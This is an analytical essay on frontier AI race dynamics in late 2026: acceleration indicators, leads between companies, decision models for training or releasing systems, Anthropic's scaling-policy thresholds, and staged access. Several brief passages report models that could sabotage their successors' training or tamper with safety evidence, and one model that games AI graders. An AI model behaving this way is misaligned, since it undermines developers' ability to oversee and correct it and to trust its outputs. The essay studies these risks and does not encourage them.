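The share of AI research that AI systems carry out is the best indicator of how fast a pathway may unfold. If that share rises and research speeds up as a result, a lead of weeks could grow to months, or a laggard could suddenly catch up. The 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours is partial evidence of this share. But a success rate on selected tasks doesn't measure the share of all research that AI does, and neither figure measures how much faster the research goes.

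CFG's Take-off illustrates the difference with invented numbers. By mid-2026 in the story, AI agents have doubled the pace at which companies improve their algorithms, but overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast because the companies lack the computing power to run all the experiments their agents could propose.

The most striking evidence of acceleration comes from OpenAI's own measurements of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) read the logarithms of these figures off OpenAI's chart. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 0.91 for GPT-4, then hardly moved from late 2023 through 2025. In 2026 they dropped to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. Parekh estimates that the 2026 drop was about five times the total drop over the previous three years,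 or roughly fifteen times the pace.

The change is much smaller on another measure. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests of AI ability into one scale. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and the best public models of November 2026 score about 174. That is 24 points in a little over 15 months, or about 19 a year, compared with about 15 a year over the period from April 2024. Progress may well have sped up, but by roughly a quarter on this scale, and revisions to the index could account for part of that.

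The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because a given fall in perplexity doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability. Neither figure shows what caused the improvement, since larger training runs or better data could also have improved OpenAI's models, whether or not AI did the research.

Direct tests of research work give more reason for doubt. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the result as "not yet". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

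This is good evidence that AI cannot yet take over a research organisation, but weaker evidence against a partial feedback loop, because Epoch studies AI and doesn't train frontier models. An AI company could speed up its work a great deal by automating code and experiments, even if its agents still wrote poor articles. The effect probably depends partly on whether a computer can check the results. The blogger thezvi found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems and was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but was bad at working out what its user wanted. Such a system could speed up research that a computer can check while degrading other research unnoticed.

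### Who is ahead, and by how much

The size of the gap between the leading companies shows whether they are in a close race or one is clearly ahead. In late November 2026 the gap was very small. Parekh reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were tied at about 174 on Epoch's index. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, having just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That lead depended on running Fable at its most expensive setting, and thezvi noted that the leaders were tied at 62 one setting lower.

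The ranking of models also depends on the kind of work. When GPT-6 Astra came top of Epoch's index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, Lee broke the scores down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering, which matters more for automating AI research. By October, according to Mantell and Stewart, Gemini 4 Argon had drawn level with Fable 5.1 at 166, which means Fable's overall score had moved by two points between the two reports. At 15 points a year, two points represent less than two months of progress, which is too small a gap to base a plan on.

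Release dates also suggest that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are close together. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from all three between 9 and 18 November.

These comparisons cover only publicly available models, and a company's real lead may lie in models it has not released. OpenAI's unreleased model already had a lower perplexity than any model on sale. Perplexity can't be used to compare that model with rivals' unreleased ones, because each company measures it on its own data. In CFG's Take-off, FrontierAI keeps its newest model for its own research and eventually releases a system that is five months out of date. A planner should treat it as a warning when a leading company stops releasing its best models or sharply restricts their use, because public scores could stay level for some time while a single leader pulled away.

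The gap between the United States and China helps show whether a race between companies could become one between states. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. It cites a September estimate that open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download), many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind the frontier. It suggests that the lag could grow to nine months.

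It gives two reasons. The US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and American developers have made it harder to train other models on their models' outputs. China's own chips do not yet make up for the reduced access to computing power. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming accelerator performs 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin chip performs 50 quadrillion when running models.

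The nine months are a projection, though, and the 18-point gap may partly reflect a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method, which added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. Tom's Hardware also cites Epoch for a general gap of six to seven months between Chinese and American models, but this appears to be the figure that Mantell and Stewart give for cybersecurity alone.

That figure is more useful as a measure of the open-weight lag, which indicates how close advanced AI is to spreading widely. In October, the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If the lag stays that long, a company that discovers a dangerous hacking ability in its own system has about half a year before anyone can download a similar one. Defenders would have to find and repair the weaknesses it could exploit in that time.

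A lag in months can also hide how much people can already do with open-weight models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argued that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. They warned against using one set of tests for every period, because each test reflects what its writers cared about at the time. For a developer deciding whether to publish weights, a model's absolute ability matters more than its distance from the leader, because a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a better one appears.

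The US–China gap and the open-weight lag are hard to tell apart now because Kimi K3.1 Pro is both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model. The two would diverge if Chinese developers stopped releasing the weights of their strongest models. TecAdmin already lists Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max among the models that nobody can download. If other Chinese developers also withheld their weights, powerful models would be less likely to spread widely, but a rivalry between states could continue as before.

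### How much governments control

The remaining sign is the degree of state control, which no index measures. The tightened rules on renting chips show that the US government is willing to restrict what foreign competitors can buy, but that is much less control than directing development. The Government Office for Science described American policy as having moved from emphasizing safety to putting growth first, with little regulation.

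Companies still make many of the decisions that a state programme would take over. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI restricted its most capable security model to customers it had approved. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, mainly to organisations that pass its checks. A government that wanted control of these abilities would start by choosing the customers itself.

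CFG's Take-off describes what the change might look like from inside a company. Officials join company boards, the National Security Agency vets AI staff, executives spend more of their time in classified meetings, and the President bargains with a chief executive over which model to release. None of these steps requires a government to own the company, and some would be public, so researchers could record them as they happened.

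The readings for late November 2026 fit a close race better than any other pathway, with open-weight systems trailing by roughly half a year in at least one dangerous field. It is much less clear whether the race has the rapid feedback that would make it most dangerous. This judgement could change quickly, because one unreleased model might create a single leader, and one serious attack could lead a government to take control.

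### Stories without probabilities

A detailed scenario can mislead because each added detail makes it easier to picture but can only lower the chance that all of it comes true. People who judge the more detailed version more likely are making a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

CFG's Take-off has four baseline assumptions: AI takes over its own development, huge investments in computing pay off, governments back their national champions, and the race overrides safety. Suppose that a reader gives the first a 70% chance, and gives each of the others 70% if those before it hold. All four then hold with a probability of

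0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24.

If the two endings are equally likely, each has a 12% probability before accounting for the named companies, the dates or the attempted attack with an engineered virus. Yet after several pages of the story, a reader may find it more believable than the bare claim that AI could start to improve itself.

Some kinds of future are also easier to imagine vividly than others. When the Government Office for Science had researchers present its 2023 scenarios to members of the public, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the main opportunities. The scenarios were designed to include many problems, so the result is unsurprising, but ministers and executives may respond in the same way.

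Most sets of scenarios give no probabilities that could correct these impressions. The Government Office for Science left likelihoods out of the scope of its 2026 scenarios, and CFG chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought. Readers may then infer probabilities from the number of scenarios without noticing. Two of the government's five scenarios have slower progress and one has a take-off, which can look like odds of 40% and 20%. Those proportions are not evidence of how likely each outcome is, because the scenarios were chosen to contrast with one another.

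Without probabilities, it is also hard to tell when a scenario has failed. In CFG's Plateau scenario, AI progress levels off by late 2026. The scores from November 2026 are strong evidence against that timing, but planners cannot rule out slow progress, because the Slow Burn scenario puts the slowdown after 2028.

Defenders reply that critics judge scenarios as if they were forecasts. The Government Office for Science distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which people don't know even the range of possible outcomes and can't resolve the uncertainty by calculation. On this view, a scenario is useful if it exposes a policy that would fail under conditions nobody had considered, even if the scenario is unlikely and never comes true.

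Open Philanthropy's experience somewhat supports this. Small modelling choices could have changed the results of its rough spreadsheet, so the team tried many combinations of assumptions and looked for conclusions that held under most of them. Scenario planners do something similar without the numbers.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, set out to study both which scenarios are most likely and which strategies work best across them.

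The defence is convincing for measures that help on every pathway, such as protecting model weights. It doesn't help with measures that do good on one pathway and harm on another. Publishing the weights of a strong model may prevent one company from gaining too much power, but it also gives the model to criminals. Suppose that publication would do 10 units of good if a single leader is otherwise on the way, and 4 units of harm if not. It is worthwhile on average only if the chance of a single leader, *p*, satisfies

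10*p* > 4(1 − *p*), or *p* > 4/14, about 29%.

The planner doesn't need a precise forecast to use this. A planner who puts the chance anywhere between 5% and 15% should keep the weights private, and one who puts it between 50% and 80% should publish them. Only a planner whose estimate is near 29% needs to know more, and should first check the gap between the leading companies.

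## Deciding whether to train, wait or release

A developer close to transformative AI must decide whether to train the system, whether to use it inside the company, and whether to release it. Public debate is mostly about release, though much of the danger can come earlier.

Once a system is trained, somebody can steal its model weights. Waiting before training therefore avoids the risk of theft that a company would carry throughout the wait if it trained the system first.

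Internal use gives the system real work, often on the company's own code and experiments. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems that staff rely on heavily could tamper with the training of their successors, or with the evidence the company uses to judge whether they are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers a misaligned model more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use inside the company than through use by customers.

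Release adds the danger of misuse by outsiders and shows rivals what is possible. It also brings in revenue, lets independent researchers find faults, and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. A company can later withdraw a system that runs only on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published.

A rule that covers only release does not govern the decisions to train a model or to use it internally. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before both steps and to let regulators block either one.

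### When waiting is the safer choice

A simple model helps to show what the choice depends on. Suppose a company can go ahead now or wait, where "going ahead" may mean any of the three steps. Let

- *a* be the risk of catastrophe if the company goes now,
- *b* be the risk if it waits and then goes first anyway,
- *c* be the risk if a rival goes first, and
- *p* be the chance that a rival does so during the wait.

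If the company waits, the risk is (1 − *p*)*b* + *pc*, which is the same as *b* + *p*(*c* − *b*). Waiting is better when

*b* + *p*(*c* − *b*) < *a*.

The two choices are equally risky when *p* = (*a* − *b*)/(*c* − *b*). Here are three cases with invented values.

| Risk of going now (*a*) | Risk after waiting (*b*) | Risk if a rival goes first (*c*) | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 30% | 60% |
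| 20% | 15% | 30% | 33% |
| 20% | 5% | 21% | 94% |

In the top row, the company should wait unless it thinks a rival is more than 60% likely to get there first. In the middle row, the extra time adds much less safety, so a one-in-three chance of losing the race justifies going now. In the bottom row, the rival is almost as careful as the company, so the company should wait unless the rival is nearly certain to go first. A company that considers only who is ahead (*p*) neglects three other numbers that matter just as much.

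The model has assumed that going first removes the danger from everyone else. That is a large assumption. Suppose instead that if the company goes now and avoids a catastrophe, later rivals still bring a 15% risk of one. The risk of going now becomes

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.32.

That is higher than the 30% risk if a rival goes first, so waiting wins at every value of *p*, even 100%.

This result holds only if *b* and *c* already include whatever happens afterwards. If the same 15% risk follows in every case, *b* rises from 5% to about 19%, *c* rises from 30% to about 41%, and the break-even *p* returns to exactly 60%. So later rivals strengthen the case for waiting only if going now would leave them more dangerous than waiting would. That could easily happen if, for instance, a system built in a hurry is too unreliable to use for defence. A company that wants to go first to stop others therefore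 needs to explain how its system would stop them.

### What the model leaves out

The chance of theft makes waiting riskier once the weights exist. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals them during the wait, and a 50% chance that the thief then causes a catastrophe. This adds about 5 percentage points to the risk of waiting and lowers the break-even *p* in the first example from 60% to 40%. A company that has not yet trained the system can wait without this risk, because it has no weights to steal.

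The chance to learn more about the system is a reason to wait, and it may be most of the reason why *b* is lower than *a*. A 20% risk could mean that the system is equally likely to have a 2% risk or a 38% risk. If testing shows which, the company can go ahead if the risk is 2% and keep working if it is 38%. If that work brings the 38% down to 8%, the average risk after waiting is 5%. But if no available test can tell the two cases apart, much of this benefit disappears.

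Rivals also react to each other, so the same two companies, with the same technology, could both go ahead or both wait, depending on what each expects of the other. Suppose both face the numbers in the first example, and each believes the other is 70% likely to go ahead. That is above the 60% threshold, so both go ahead. If each had been confident that the other would wait, both would have waited, and that belief would have been correct too.

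Finally, the model includes only catastrophes. A year's delay also postpones new medicines and cheaper services, as well as fraud and lost jobs. These effects probably matter little if waiting cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, but they could determine whether waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by only a small fraction of a percentage point.

### A model of the race itself

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivals affect one another's precautions. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise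 causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams do not care who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The parameter μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. It is easiest to see when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so that each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team was going to win 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. Gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so

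*s* = μ/(*en*),

and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). When μ is at least *en*, the teams choose total safety.

Putting μ = 2 into the formulas for this case and two others gives the following risks of disaster.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
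| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when there are more teams or more enmity between them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to make up for it. When all capabilities are known to everyone, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level is the capability gap between the top two teams divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes no precautions if the two are level.

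The result on the number of teams has an exception when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Extra teams then reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The finding about enmity seems the most believable, since it assumes little more than that people take fewer risks to beat a rival whose victory they could accept. The finding about knowledge is less secure. In the model, companies use information about a rival only to decide how fast to go. Real companies could also use it to check that a rival is keeping a promise to slow down, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder. Companies can also hardly avoid knowing about each other's progress when they publish their test scores. The near tie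 of late November 2026 looks like the worst case in the model, because the leaders are well informed and almost level. Real companies do take precautions in that position, presumably because the people who run them care about more than the race, including the law, their reputation and their own lives.

### The unilateralist's curse and "better us than them"

Someone may act too early even if no one is hostile. When several actors can each take a step alone and judge its value independently, it will happen if even one of them is optimistic enough. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

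Suppose that five well-meaning companies could release a system that is in fact too dangerous, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

With ten companies it is 89%. No company in this example is reckless or greedy, but the decision falls to whichever one makes the largest optimistic error.

As a remedy, each company can demand stronger evidence than it would if it were alone. If that cuts each company's chance of error to 5%, the chance of a release falls to 23%. The companies can also decide together. If three of the five have to agree, the chance is about 6% even with the original error rate. A vote helps much less if all five rely on the same flawed test, because they will tend to be wrong together. When any one party can veto a step, the curse has the opposite effect, because the most pessimistic party can block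 something worthwhile.

This is a good reason for the high bar that Karnofsky wanted before any developer takes a real risk on the grounds that others would take a bigger one. A developer who finds that argument convincing has probably underestimated its own risk or overestimated its rivals', and small errors are enough to make the argument look convincing. In the first example, the break-even *p* falls from 60% to 29% if the company puts its own risk at 15% instead of 20% and a rival's at 40% instead of 30%. Executives who stand to become rich and famous by going first may well make errors of that size without noticing.

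Any developer can also make the same argument. Two companies can each sincerely believe that the other is more dangerous, and at least one of them must be wrong. Still, the bar for acting cannot be so high that careful developers never act, whatever the others are doing, because then the least careful developer decides for everybody.

### Whether postponing failure makes it worse

All of this assumes that safety work done while waiting is good. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne offer an argument that it may not be. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse.

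The argument, applied to AI, has four premises. A serious safety failure, such as one that kills 10,000 people, is certain to happen eventually. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. And we should not do what we expect to make things worse. It follows that we should not take safety measures.

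Cappelen and colleagues respond to the objection that failure is not certain. They argue that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect control becomes increasingly hard to achieve while doing damage stays easy. Even if AI also improves our defences, they expect the balance between safety and danger to fluctuate, and one bad moment late on could be catastrophic.

These are reasons to expect some failures, but they don't show that a catastrophe is inevitable, and the argument weakens quickly if it isn't. If an early failure would cause 1 unit of harm for certain and a later one would cause 10, a safety measure is worth having as long as it leaves less than a 10% chance of the later failure. If the later failure would cause 1,000 units, that chance has to be below 0.1%. So the argument should most worry people who expect both enormous stakes and mediocre safety.

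The focus on the first failure is also questionable. In one of the paper's own examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times deadlier, but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues accept that we should save the village, but doubt that AI failures are as independent of one another as these attacks.

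For a developer deciding whether to wait, the most useful reply to the argument is that waiting doesn't work like chalk, which lets the climber go higher. A company that holds its AI at the same level of power while it improves safety keeps the climber where she is, so the third premise fails. The argument does apply to safety measures that companies treat as permission to build something more powerful, and it gives some reason to be wary of those. It may also apply to a pause during which chips and algorithms keep improving, if the company then jumps straight to a far more powerful system. But it gives no reason to go ahead now. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from it.

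### How companies turn the choice into thresholds

In practice, AI companies use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards, rather than publishing estimates of *a*, *b*, *c* and *p*. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are all based on this idea, and Anthropic's is the clearest example of how competition affects it.

The original version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and matching safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures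 to keep the risk acceptable. In terms of the break-even model, this pledge depended only on *a*. If the company's own risk was too high, it would wait, whatever the values of *p* and *c*.

Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. Firstpost reports that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others press on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may be less safe. It conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. This is the case for counting inaction risk, and it can be correct. In the arithmetic above, an unconditional pledge to wait increases the total risk when *p* is high enough and *c* is well above *a*.

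The remaining commitments are conditional. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. In both situations, *p* or *c* is low. Where both are high, the policy requires no delay. If the company goes ahead mainly because others are just as risky, it must acknowledge the risk in a report approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

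Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep existing safeguards or improve on them | Show that individuals and small teams could not do catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model |
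| AI replaces the rare experts needed for new weapons of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | Show the same for well-resourced groups |
| Staff rely heavily on AI systems that could sabotage important work | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Show that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
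| AI automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Log all critical development work, test alignment, pursue ambitious security projects and publish reports with outside review | Show that states, insiders up to the chief executive, and the AI systems themselves could not cause a catastrophe |

The bottom row matters most for the deployment problem. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as in any sustained period without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. At that speed, one year brings two years' progress. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

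The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. This does not show that the company has met the threshold in its policy, which measures gains in what AI can do against a period when AI contributed little to research. METR's baseline is a year in which AI was probably contributing already. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, says that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, which is weak evidence that the company has declared this threshold met.

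Thresholds are attractive because a company can agree to them before it has a valuable product to lose. They work only if someone can tell when a model has crossed one. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It then revised the threshold's wording at least twice by July. Each change may have been an improvement, but a threshold is a weak constraint when the company sets it, judges whether a model has crossed it and revises it by itself.

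The rules on internal use are also fairly loose. Under the February text, Anthropic has 30 days to publish a discussion of a newly significant internal model after deciding that the model belongs in its risk reports, so staff may have been using it for weeks before outsiders learn about it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance contains nothing binding on internal deployment.

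According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders saw the February rewrite as a broken promise, and some concluded that no company's safety commitments were worth anything. They have a point even if Anthropic's reasoning about competition is right. A pledge to pause was partly a signal to rivals, who could risk waiting a little longer if they believed it. Without the pledge, each rival has reason to raise its estimate of *p*. If every company adopted the same conditions, they could all race ahead without violating their policies, each citing the others as the reason.

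The conditions could also have the opposite effect. Unlike an unconditional pledge, a promise to match competitors who can prove that they are careful gives them a reason to produce that proof. In November 2026 the leading companies' public models were nearly equal in capability, so Anthropic could hardly claim the clear lead that would oblige it to wait on its own. The promise to match therefore matters more for now, and it depends on companies being able to show one another convincing evidence of safety.

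## If AI spreads widely and no developer keeps a lead

A company can decide to wait, or to keep a system to itself, only while few others have anything like it. If AI spreads widely, no company keeps that advantage for long. AI could spread in two ways. It could improve at any speed while hospitals, banks and ministries take decades to reorganise around it. Or dangerous abilities could appear at a leading company and turn up in open-weight models a few months later, before anyone has reorganised. Both can happen at once, because criminals can use these models to attack a hospital that has barely started using AI.

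### Why adoption could take decades

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They argue that a new ability has to pass through several stages before it changes society. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and industries then rearrange their jobs and rules. Each stage can only go so fast, so a sudden jump in what AI can do doesn't cause an equally sudden change in the economy.

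Building products is slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took over two decades because safety limited how much they could practise at each step. Test results can also be misleading. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which partly gave away the answer during testing.

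Adoption takes time even when safety isn't a concern. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their factories before they gained much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about 25% more productive in the hours when they used AI. At that rate, a 10% gain in overall labour productivity would require people to use AI in 40% of all working hours, more than ten times the study's upper estimate of use.

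If harm and benefit both come from using AI, governments have many chances to intervene after a model exists. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policy to build resilience, society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, such as licences to build powerful models or bans on open weights.

They also argue that some resilience measures help in any future, including early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Others, such as promoting competition and open model releases, help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue those too, but cautiously, and be ready to change course.

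### What the critics accept

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, saw recursive self-improvement as central to the disagreement and was surprised that the essay hardly discussed it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the technology, such as regulation and institutions that resist change. In a footnote, they granted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI came to improve itself.

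Narayanan (2026) later made that condition part of the main claim in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers. He called the framework correct and useful unless and until there is a discontinuity, and added that he was not very worried about recursive self-improvement.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of the argument but rejects the half about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he pointed to cyberattacks and biological weapons and suggested that AI's unforeseen abilities could justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan, replying in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), conceded that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational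 adoption.

This concession means that slow adoption is no reason to worry less about misuse, so the case against restricting models needs a separate argument that defenders can keep up if society invests in them.

### How the view fares against the evidence of 2026

On adoption, the evidence mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. In their reply to Thompson, they note that he found average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. *AI #193*, a November issue of thezvi's newsletter, quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who put adoption among the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, at about 50% with very low spending. It also quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who still meets companies in the top 100 that don't use AI coding agents. These are informed remarks, not survey results, but they support the same view.

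The newsletter also reports that Cisco plans to have two people rewrite 98% of its old code within two years, which could count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Old software that nobody dares to change slows adoption. If AI can replace it cheaply, better technology will have removed a barrier that they expect to last.

Meanwhile, AI's abilities have improved sharply. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a later issue of the newsletter, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous old problem about prime numbers. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, which never included AI ceasing to improve. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI system that raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers would not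 disprove the persuasion prediction, because people often give willingly.

Narayanan's condition about a discontinuity is more in doubt. According to *AI #193*, Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Such progress would speed up the invention of methods, but it would overturn the normal-technology view only if it also shortened the later stages, for instance by making new products reliable enough for hospitals much sooner. For now, slow adoption seems a sensible forecast for ordinary work, but it looks like a poor guide to how much time defenders have.

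### Why control at the developer stops working

A developer that keeps model weights on its own computers can limit misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, watching for suspicious ones, checking who its customers are and closing their accounts. Most of these measures stop mattering once a comparable open-weight model exists, because people can run that model on their own machines, where no company sees their requests, and retrain it until it no longer refuses. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six or seven months in hacking ability, as Epoch AI estimated in October, then a developer's controls delay misuse for hacking by about that long.

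Narayanan and Kapoor think training a model to refuse was always a weak defence, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model lacks. For example, an attacker trying to trick an employee into revealing a password might collect public information about the employee, ask a model for a persuasive email and later use the stolen password. A marketing department might make the same request. The harm comes from combining the steps, which happens outside the model.

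They conclude that the main defences have to be where the attack arrives. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against a fraudulent message no matter which person or model wrote it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that governments could stop the copying, because the core techniques for building AI are well known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They may underrate the importance of chips, since American export rules could make Chinese open-weight models lag further behind. But that would only delay the copying, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with the extra time.

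### Giving defenders access first

Staged access means giving defenders a dangerous ability before anyone else. It is a form of defensive deployment, which means reducing the danger from other AI systems by using powerful AI that is judged safe. Two releases in 2026 used staged access in different ways.

In the spring, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing to selected organisations that build or protect important software, instead of putting it on general sale. OpenAI released a model more widely but restricted its hacking abilities. Its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes a release that began with a limited set of organisations and then extended to paying ChatGPT users, with a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

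Anthropic now does something similar by reserving Mythos 5.2 mainly for organisations it has checked. Anthropic expanded its cyber verification programme in October, according to *AI #189*. Restricting an ability lets the public use the rest of the model, but it works only if nobody can get round the safeguards.

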